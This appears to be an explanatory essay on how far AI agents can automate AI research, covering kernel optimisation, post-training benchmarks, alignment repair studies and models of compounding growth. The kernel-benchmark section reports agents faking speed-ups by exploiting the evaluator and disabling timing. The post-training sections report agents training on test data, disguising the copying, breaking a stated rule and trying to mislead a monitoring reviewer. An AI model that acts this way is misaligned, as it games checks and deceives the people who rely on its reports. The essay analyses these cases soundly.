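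Models also save computing time by keeping training runs going. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a short description of the problem. In about two hours, Claude tested the settings one at a time, found the debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic would normally expect this to take two to three days.

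### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy (2026), a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler loop called autoresearch in March. A coding agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model has improved. The agent then starts again. The public version runs on a single chip.

Fortune (2026) reported that an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied them to a larger, though still small, model. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the model used in the search had a depth of 12 and the larger one had a depth of 24. The time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. The test on a larger model matters because some of the changes may have scored well in the search only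 by chance.

Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, an 11% saving would normally take six or seven weeks, so two days was fast. But changes made in the weeks before autoresearch started had already cut the training time from 3.04 hours in late January to 2.02 hours, a much larger saving than the agent's.

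METR (2026) treats results like those from AlphaEvolve and autoresearch as anecdotes about what agents can do. It proposes comparing agents with people on public challenges where progress accumulates, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. This would also show whether agents still find improvements after people have found the easier ones.

### Kernel benchmarks and false speed-ups

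KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025, tests whether models can write fast kernels. It contains 250 tasks in PyTorch, a standard library for machine learning, ranging from single operations to whole networks. Its main score counts a kernel only if it is correct and more than p times as fast as the original:

fast_p = number of kernels that are correct and more than p times as fast ÷ number of tasks

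If a model writes correct kernels for 60 of 100 tasks, but 25 of them are faster than the original, fast₁ is 25%. When the benchmark was released, the best models matched PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks.

Since then, agents that write, test and revise kernels have improved on code already in use. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), Meta reported speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times for one production workload. The agent combined matrix multiplication with the normalisation step that followed, so less data moved in and out of fast memory. Meta also reported that development time fell from weeks to hours.

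Other gains are smaller. A solver described in *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) cut the running time of matrix multiplication on Huawei's Ascend chips by 6.55% through better tiling alone. The solver's settings give a kernel-writing agent a better starting point, so this figure excludes the agent's own work. *Aster* (2026) describes a kernel for protein structure prediction that ran in 1,114 microseconds, about 4% less than the 1,161 taken by a rival AI system's kernel. The team had to restart its search because it had first used a different software setup on the chip, which made the results hard to compare.

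Averages can also hide cases where a new kernel is slower. In one experiment in *CAKE* (2026), an agent's kernel for Nvidia's B200 chip averaged a 1.27-fold speed-up over four matrix shapes but ran at 0.94 times the original speed on one of them. Further work raised the speed on that shape to 1.02 times the original and the average speed-up to 1.33-fold. In another experiment, the reported 1.14-fold speed-up was measured against the agent's first working version, so it is weak evidence of whether the result would beat an expert's kernel.

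Some reported speed-ups have been false. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that it claimed produced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch code. Outside programmers found that one kernel, reported to be 150 times as fast, was about three times slower. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Such an exploit can work when the evaluator runs the original code first and leaves the correct answer in memory. If the new kernel gets the same block of memory for its output, it can appear to have computed the answer when it has not.

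METR described another false speed-up that year. OpenAI's o3 was supposed to write a fast kernel, but it wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already computed. The code also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so the measured time was too short.

Developers can prevent many of these exploits by running the evaluator separately, clearing memory between tests and not letting the agent edit the checks. In *SLAI T-Rex*, for example, the agent could read the accuracy test but not change it. False speed-ups are also easy to notice in use, because the training run takes as long as before. They waste effort but don't make the next model more capable.

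Rare errors in a kernel's output are more dangerous because they can damage a model without slowing its training. A kernel that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests, but a training run may call it many millions of times. For the attention kernel, AlphaEvolve checked every proposal on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

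### How close this comes to research

Optimising a kernel may take considerable programming skill, but it meets all three conditions for a narrow route. Changes to the learning algorithm come closer to research. Suppose an agent raises the learning rate and the small model improves more in five minutes. Over several weeks, the same change might make training unstable or produce a worse final model. A machine can still compute the five-minute score, but the score no longer measures what the developer wants to know.

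Testing every change at full scale would be far too expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, 700 five-minute experiments on one chip would cost about $117, while 700 experiments as large as Olmo 3's full training run would cost about $1.9 billion. Someone therefore has to decide which results from small experiments are worth testing on larger models.

Developers can reduce the need for such decisions by testing changes on a series of increasingly large models. The leaderboard rules for nanochat, Karpathy's small-model project, already include a version of this. According to Mintlify's copy of the rules, a change must be faster than the current record and work at different model depths. Software could run these tests and plot the trend, but the models are all small, so the trend may not continue at the scale of a leading model.

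Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest training runs, but researchers can already make some predictions from very small models, and further research could improve those predictions. If such experiments became reliable enough, a model could find better learning algorithms by trial and error, much as AlphaEvolve finds better tile sizes.

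## Agents that run a whole post-training job

An agent can also combine several narrow routes in one job. Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Suppose a developer gives an agent the bug-fixing model before any post-training, a target benchmark and a few hours on a chip. The agent has to find or write training data, choose a method and its settings, run the training, read the score and decide what to try next. The developer sets the objective and a machine computes the score, so the job meets two of the three conditions for a narrow route. Whether it meets the third is less clear, because nobody gives the agent a procedure.

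### Ten hours with a small model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this job. It paired four small base models of up to 4 billion weights with seven benchmarks. For each pairing, an agent got ten hours on one H100 chip and internet access, but no starter code or data. The rules forbade it to train on the test questions, alter the evaluation or submit a different model. Another language model checked for cheating, and a run that broke the rules got the untrained model's score.

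Claude Opus 4.6 was the best agent in the original tests. The table compares the models it post-trained with the untrained models and with the developers' official post-trained versions. "With examples" means that the untrained model's prompt included a few worked examples.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |
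| School mathematics | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Health advice | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| Creative writing | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 51.1 |

Each benchmark's weight in the average is proportional to:

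1 ÷ (official score − untrained score)

Closing the whole gap on any one benchmark therefore adds about 6.2 points to the average. Function calling accounts for all of the agent's lead over the untrained models given examples. On the other benchmarks, ten hours of training did about as well as a better prompt. Rank and colleagues expected scores to reach about 30% fairly easily, because untrained models often give the right answer in the wrong format, which simple fine-tuning fixes.

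Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a Google model to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's official version. The agent had to improve only this one skill, while Google needed its version to be good at many things. In several other runs, the same agent trained on this benchmark's test questions, apparently because the public copy of the data labels them "train". The judge was supposed to catch such runs, but it may have missed some.

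Newer agents do much better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives scores for only one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, so its results aren't directly comparable with the averages above. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the untrained model's score from 4.5 to 36.5. The official version scored 44.8, so the agent closed about 79% of the gap. Its version beat the official one on function calling but scored only 13.6 on creative writing, compared with 49.2 for the official one.

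Better agents did not always follow the rules more closely. The judge flagged Opus 4.6 more than any other agent, 12 times in 84 runs. In one run, Opus copied test problems into its training data and added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's models to write training data. After hours of failed training, it used them anyway, probably because the rule was no longer in its context window.

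### Carrying out a plan and changing it

A benchmark score doesn't show whether an agent carried out a mediocre plan well or chose a good plan. Lim, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI*, separated these abilities using records of 1,338 *PostTrainBench* runs. They define a strategy as the training algorithm, the source of the data and the sequence of training stages. Execution covers everything else, such as fixing bugs, formatting data and tuning the learning rate. The distance from the best possible score then has two parts:

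total gap = (best possible score − best score with the chosen strategy) + (best score with the chosen strategy − agent's score)

Suppose the best possible score is 80, fine-tuning alone can reach 65, and an agent that uses only fine-tuning gets 60. The agent can gain at most 5 points by fine-tuning better, and the remaining 15 points require a different strategy.

Agents rarely changed strategy between consecutive training attempts, doing so in only 74 of 3,557 pairs (2.1%). Their choice of strategy depended more on the agent than on the task. Claude Code usually started by fine-tuning all the weights, while OpenAI's Codex usually trained a small set of additional weights, regardless of the benchmark. Lim and colleagues call the agents reliable executors, which seems generous, since the researchers could verify that training had started in only 900 of the 1,338 runs.

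They then tried to get Opus 4.6 to reconsider its strategy, using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and three of the benchmarks. First they gave Opus a journal of its experiments, a library of training advice and a second agent that diagnosed problems. With this help, Opus closed 75.1% of the gap to the official version, up from 48.6%. It adopted all 22 of the second agent's suggestions about execution but none of its 21 about strategy. In one run, Opus wrote a reinforcement learning script but never ran it.

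When a person reviewed the plan before training, the agent accepted a different strategy and stuck to it. Telling the agent to switch strategies in the middle of a run worked better. On school mathematics, the redirected run finished 17.44 points above the original, with the same time remaining. When told only to reconsider, without a named alternative, the agent kept its strategy every time.

These experiments are small. The redirected runs covered one trajectory per benchmark, and the researchers chose when to redirect the agent and which alternative to give it. They used Opus 4.6 because newer Claude models varied more between runs or trained on test data, so the results may not describe current agents.

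Inflexibility also matters less if trying every strategy is cheap. The alternatives that Opus 4.6 refused were standard ones, such as adding reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. A simple program could start ten copies of the agent, assign each a different strategy and keep the best result. Rank and colleagues estimate that each job in their benchmark uses up to $30 of chip time, so ten would cost up to about $300. Developers could also train agents to switch strategies. Lim and colleagues suggest using pairs of runs that branch from the same point, where one continues and the other changes course. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates post-training jobs for agents to learn from.

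Trying every strategy takes far more computation with a large model. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign at Amazon in which agents post-trained an Nvidia model with 30 billion weights over several weeks. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same code. One ran the recipe unchanged to measure random variation, and each of the others tried a different kind of change. Another agent then read all the results and wrote the plan for the next round.

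The goal was a high score in a public Nvidia competition on reasoning puzzles. The agents also had an internal test that they could run without submitting an entry.

| Round | Internal test | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries when the team wrote its report. In the third round, the agents greatly improved their score on the internal test, mainly by training on equation puzzles, but the competition score barely changed. The planning agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and looked for changes that might lower them while raising the competition score.

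This looks like the change of direction that Lim and colleagues rarely saw, though the agent was following rules that people had written. Under those rules, the competition score took priority, and the planning agent had to try other kinds of change when progress stalled. People had also built and checked the starting code and abandoned an earlier design in which agents had specialised roles. The agent recognised when its rules applied, which is a useful part of research, but it could correct itself against a trusted outside score. The last gain of 0.01 could be luck, since the system checked the public leaderboard after every round and the team has run the campaign only once.

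Another way to reduce the resources needed to choose changes is to train a model to predict which ones are worth testing. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, cite AI4AI-Bench, a benchmark of algorithm design, among the evidence that current agents can run complex experiments but struggle to find changes that bring meaningful improvements. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, to find better changes. The model read a recipe for training a small language model from scratch, along with the results of earlier experiments, and proposed one change. Its reward was the expected reduction in the small model's prediction error.

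Testing every proposal for real would have cost more than $16 million, so GPT-6 Sol instead predicted each proposal's gain from the records of 100 real experiments. Three times during training, the team ran the proposals with the highest predicted gains and added the results to the records. The predictor picked the better of two proposals 61% of the time with these updates, but eventually only 37% of the time without them. That is worse than guessing, and it happened because Qwen had learned to make proposals that the predictor overrated.

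The trained model's proposals reduced error by an average of 0.017 bits per byte on new tasks that used ordinary language models. Before training, Qwen's proposals had made the small models worse on average. Proposals from GPT-6 Sol, a leading commercial model, reduced error by an average of 0.006 bits per byte, even with the records of 300 experiments. The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 51.7% of these cases, so its higher average came mostly from winning by larger margins.

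Choosing which experiment to run is part of general research ability, but here the choice could be scored automatically, and a fairly small model could learn to make it. This weakens the argument from inability, because a developer might see poor research judgement in a general-purpose model while a specialised one had learned the part that mattered. However, the result covers only single changes to a given recipe, not whole research projects, and GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, wrote the code for each experiment.

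### Repairing unwanted behaviour

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of post-training jobs that aimed to make models safer, not more capable. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

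People did a great deal before the agents started:

- They defined each failure, chose three to five benchmarks to measure it, and checked the benchmarks by reading examples and model responses.
- They kept another benchmark hidden, to test whether a repair worked more widely.
- They wrote the scoring rule and a check that rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.
- They built the scaffold, in which four agents surveyed the research literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results.
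- They banned training on benchmark data or on answers from stronger models, and had another copy of Opus 4.8 inspect the code for each method before it ran.

The agents could choose the data and the training method, but each attempt got only about 30 minutes on one chip. The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new model closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which favours methods that work on every benchmark. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps, the ordinary mean is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%.

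The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the hidden benchmark, and the fixes worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The samples were so small that the check for degradation could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

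The agents were also more flexible than those Lim and colleagues studied. On two of the failures, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference training once preference training worked better. This may be because each attempt started in a fresh session and the agents could see one another's scores, so they had less reason to persist with their first idea.

Much of the success depended on the choice of benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but on two related benchmarks it closed only 2.0% of one gap and widened the other by 11.9%. The agents were good at raising whatever score they were given, and people had to make sure the scores measured the behaviour they cared about.

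For comparison, 28 safety researchers submitted 30 proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison. On deception, Anthropic reported that Claude closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%, but the human figure is an average over six researchers' proposals, and Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

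Starting the agents from human ideas made no clear difference. This suggests they didn't need help choosing a method, at least for well-studied failures with many published fixes to adapt.

The part of the study closest to self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to repair an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial training on good behaviour, but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet could write training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used about 2,400 examples. The repaired model scored 65% on a simulated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

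A weaker model can therefore write useful training data for a stronger one, even when it has no answers from the stronger model to copy. This doesn't show that it could make the stronger model more capable. The early model may already have been able to behave well and needed only a little training, whereas a few thousand examples are less likely to teach it difficult skills it lacks. Sonnet also worked to improve the same audit score that Anthropic reported, so the 65% may partly reflect fitting the audit. Nobody tested whether the repair would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

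A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it imitated a benchmark's format in the training data while trying to avoid detection, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The monitor relied on the agents' written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not reveal their intentions there.

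### Research without a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had to decide for itself what would count as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, an agent got six days, $3,000 of access to Claude, computing power for experiments and the open internet. The papers' authors graded its work as they would a conference submission.

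The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the authors' own, dismissed them after tests on small datasets they had made or picked by hand, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that, although they finished with more than half of their Claude budget unspent.

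The agents had other AI systems review their drafts dozens of times, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviews found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, but the agents usually responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments, much as the post-training agents had ignored advice about strategy.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, and nearly all the same problems appeared. A poor scaffold or a weakness of one model is therefore less likely to explain the result.

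Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded at repairing behaviour but failed at open-ended research. The most important difference between the settings was probably that the repair agents could find out within hours whether an idea had worked. An agent can evidently run a complete post-training job without being able to automate AI research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI announced in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks.

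This makes the linking premise much less obvious but doesn't refute it. The *PostTrainBench* agents were mostly catching up with versions of small models that people had already made. Amazon's system finished just below the best human entry, and the model that Sonnet repaired scored below the released one. None of these jobs produced a leading model more capable than its developer could otherwise have made.

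The premise now depends on whether rapid growth requires open-ended research. If most progress comes from applying known methods to more data, environments and computing power, an agent could contribute a great deal without writing an acceptable paper. If known methods soon stop helping, poor judgement about new directions would hold it back. Even then, people might need to supply only a little of the missing judgement. A single instruction to change strategy raised Opus 4.6's score by more than 17 points in one run, so a small group of researchers might be able to direct a large number of agents.

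## Whether narrow gains compound

A one-time gain raises capability and then stops. A steady series of gains makes progress faster than it would otherwise be, but the pace stays constant. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each gain to bring the next one sooner. Most experiments on narrow routes measure one or a few rounds of improvement, so they can't show directly which of these patterns would result if an AI company ran the loop for years.

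### When feedback adds up to acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues built a mathematical model of the loop. The model centres on algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute.

The model describes each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers find 0.5% more improvements, the elasticity is 0.5. Two paths lead from today's efficiency to new improvements in efficiency. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and a more efficient developer can train a more capable model, which helps find improvements. Efficiency accelerates by itself if:

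a + b × c > 1

Here a is the elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency, b is their elasticity to AI capability, and c is the elasticity of capability to efficiency. Elasticities multiply along a path and add across separate paths.

The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is new improvements divided by existing efficiency. If efficiency rises by 1% and improvements rise by more than 1%, the growth rate goes up. If improvements rise by less than 1%, growth slows toward zero. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1, so steady growth has required more and more research.

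In an invented example, the direct path has a strength of 0.5 and the path through capability has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The total is 0.8, so growth dies out. Now suppose better models also write better training data and environments, which make their successors better at finding improvements, and that this path has a strength of 0.25.

| Paths | Total strength | Change in the growth rate each time efficiency doubles |
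|---|---|---|
| Direct path and capability | 0.80 | Falls by 13% |
| Generated data and environments added | 1.05 | Rises by 3.5% |
| The same, but a shortage of chips cuts the capability path to 0.2 | 0.95 | Falls by 3.4% |

Together these paths sustain an acceleration, though none could alone. A developer could therefore be right that each path is too weak by itself and still be wrong to rule out an acceleration. A bottleneck can also weaken any path, and here reducing one of them by 0.1 is enough to end the acceleration.

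Self-sustaining acceleration would also be gradual if the total were just above 1. If efficiency tripled every year at first and the total were 1.05, the rate of progress would take about nine years to double.

### How strong the loop is now

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it into three factors:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

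The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI workers. Efficiency and research effort are both assumed to have tripled each year recently, so the return is 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Doubling the compute used to train a model adds about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to 6.5 in the formula.

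The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in capability has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching models increased its research productivity by that much. Each one-point gain would then lead to another, because 15% more research would eventually produce about 15% more efficiency, which would raise capability by about one point.

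There is almost no direct evidence on the middle factor. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues started from early 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released at that time, and Anthropic's staff later said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive:

ln 4 ÷ 16 ≈ 0.09, or about 9% per point

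This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would give only 2% to 4% per point.

They also say the effect has been growing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by models had grown 100-fold in six months. Chan and colleagues conclude that gains from newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

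An average over 16 points can hide such a rise. Suppose the first eight points made researchers 1.2 times as productive and the next eight made them 3.33 times as productive, for the same fourfold total. Each of the later points would then raise productivity by about 15%, which is the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled a year, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their estimate of the current effect. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began running so many coding agents, which would raise the threshold again. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop is currently below the threshold, and it provides no evidence that the loop will stay below it.

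A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress a lot. At 9% per point, each point of progress from outside inputs eventually leads to another 0.585 points, which lead to further gains, and so on:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.585) ≈ 2.4

If these figures held for long enough, progress would settle at about 2.4 times its pace without the feedback. That would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's outcome threshold, without any self-sustaining acceleration. With the METR survey's figures, the multiple would be only about 1.2 to 1.4.

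### Gains that cannot replace one another

Adding up the paths can oversimplify if AI helps with only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues expect such partial help to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows as the parts that AI doesn't improve increasingly limit it. Amdahl's law implies the same for kernels. Some parts, such as kernels, also have little room to improve, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

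Better kernels could therefore plausibly speed up AI progress for a while, but probably won't keep accelerating it. Improvements to training data and environments have no such obvious limit, though they may have others.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises the related problem that many growth models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. These models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible.

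Tadepalli's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does on them per unit of compute. Better training data and environments mostly increase the share of tasks, while faster kernels mostly increase the work per unit of compute. The model holds the number of human researchers and chips fixed. If only the work per unit of compute increases, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Increasing only the share of tasks spreads the same chips over more tasks, so they do less on each.

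Each kind of progress has its own return to research. Growth accelerates by itself only if both returns exceed 1, so an extra path that raises one return can't make up for a shortfall in the other. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for the amount of work (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Growth accelerated by itself in 49% of simulations that drew values from these ranges. The result depended most on how fast AI gets cheaper to run on a given task, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

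AI never does all the research in this model, although the share left to people keeps shrinking. That contradicts the linking premise if "automate AI research" means automating all of it. But the model also shows how a lasting human bottleneck could limit growth. With unlimited AI labour, the most research possible is:

research by people alone × (1 ÷ share of tasks left to people)^2.56

The exponent comes from Tadepalli's estimate of how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. Research could grow at most about sixfold if people still had to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they had to do a tenth. An inability to choose research questions could therefore stop an acceleration, but perhaps only after a huge increase in research. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the real limits could be much lower.

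### Narrow and broad capability

Faster progress in AI research might not make AI better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which increases economic output. The feedback loop needs only narrow capability. Broad capability will also accelerate only if efficiency gains keep carrying over to it.

In the invented example with a total of 1.05, suppose each 1% rise in efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad capability by 0.1%. The total for broad capability is then 1.05 − 0.1 = 0.95. AI would get better at improving algorithms faster and faster, while its progress on other work slowed.

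In an extreme case, only benchmark optimisation accelerates. Agents keep finding algorithms that score better on AI research benchmarks, but they make none of the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near future than a broad one. They expect it to cover tasks that are easy to check, including much of programming and mathematics, so its economic effects could still be large but very uneven. A narrow acceleration could also become broad if, for example, a system trying to raise a benchmark score discovered a way to learn from very few examples.

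Narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. Hacking is largely programming, and Chan and colleagues give cyber operations as an example of a field where AI could become superhuman long before it does in general. A developer that expects only narrow growth still has to show that its safeguards can handle much better hackers.

### Practice data for real work

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI company could completely automate its research and still fail to produce a system that is superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their target.

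Reed thinks models become good at tasks they can practise, and that for most work the necessary data do not exist. The internet contains a great deal of advice about negotiating or running a company, but hardly any records of someone doing these things step by step. Programming is an exception because the code is itself the work. Similarly, he says, Claude can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Learning more from each example therefore doesn't help with most work, because there are no examples to learn from.

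He also doubts that a company can simulate the missing data. Human or AI researchers inside a data centre could not tell whether a simulated election campaign had taught a model to win a real one. In markets, the information may not exist until customers have decided whether to buy the product. An isolated self-improvement loop would therefore keep raising its test scores without getting much better at real work. Even in programming, according to Reed, human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept.

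Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought gives the opposing view in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which shows that learning can be much more efficient. Davidson expects automated researchers to find such a learning method fairly quickly. AI could then learn mostly from digital environments, and a small sample of real tasks might be enough to confirm that the method worked outside them. He also expects money to help, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

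Reed replies that researchers can't choose the best learning method without a varied set of real problems to test methods on. This is a good objection to the idea that AI could master every kind of work inside an isolated data centre, but a weaker one to the claim that a small sample of real tasks would be enough, because a company could collect such a sample without deploying its models throughout the economy.

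The shortage is less severe for AI research itself, because companies have records of their own experiments and can test changes to training code by running them. Reed told Transformer that even here some of the data are missing, because running huge computing clusters and judging which projects are worth pursuing depend on knowledge that people haven't written down. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds training environments for AI developers, said that a shortage of experts limits that work too. For example, there are only so many top red-teamers to hire for environments that teach models to resist prompt injection. His company sells this expertise, so he has an interest in describing it as scarce, but the many faulty environments that models have written support his claim.

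The data argument therefore makes a rapid broad acceleration less likely, but it does not rule out a narrow one. Even Reed accepts that AI systems are beginning to build themselves. He mainly objects to the inference that they will soon excel at everything else.

### Compute for experiments

Automated researchers would need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If the supply of chips stayed fixed, a company with a million automated researchers might just end up with a very long queue of experiments waiting to run.

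Whether narrow gains compound depends on whether research labour and the compute used for experiments are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, researchers can make up for fewer experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. If they are complements, extra researchers add little without extra compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated which is the case from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute were substitutes in its basic model, but complements in a second version that accounted for the growing size of leading models.

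The disagreement depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient training doesn't solve the problem. The same improvement that lets experiments use less compute also lets the company train a more powerful model, and the experiments then have to grow to match it.

More capable models also bring in more revenue, which companies can spend on more chips, creating another feedback loop. But chips and data centres take a long time to build. Outsiders would also notice this kind of growth more easily than better software, which a company could develop without new construction.

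### Friction and diminishing returns

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on training open language models, expects self-improvement to continue, but with progress closer to linear than exponential. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on his site Interconnects, he argues that models will become central to AI development but that friction at each step will use up much of the gain.

Lambert's main complaint about automated research is that it optimises one number at a time. Autoresearch can lower a model's prediction error, but a lower error doesn't guarantee that people will find the model more useful. Good researchers balance many measures at once and make many ideas work together. He says that more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting it without making the model worse at something else. If so, results like those on *PostTrainBench*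 overstate what agents can do, because an agent can make most of the measurable progress without doing the hardest part of the work.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from adding agents. One researcher can usefully direct three or four, and some can direct 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 tasks a day. An agent could assign the tasks instead, as the planning agent did in Amazon's post-training campaign, but Lambert thinks models will soon have the same difficulty as people. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar ideas. Leaders at AI companies decide who gets the most expensive computing resources, and Lambert doubts they would give billions of dollars' worth to agents working alone.

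Lambert's earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, gives an example of progress that would be hard to automate. While training Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of generated examples about following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find. An automatic search could find the same effect if it tested enough datasets on enough benchmarks, though that might be very expensive at full scale.

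The essay criticised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes many times faster within a few years. A reader who thinks a rapid intelligence explosion is likely replied below the essay that the scenario attributes only a fivefold speed-up to superhuman programmers. The reader thought threefold was more realistic. In the scenario, the larger speed-ups come after AI surpasses people at AI research as a whole, including the messy work with data that Lambert described.

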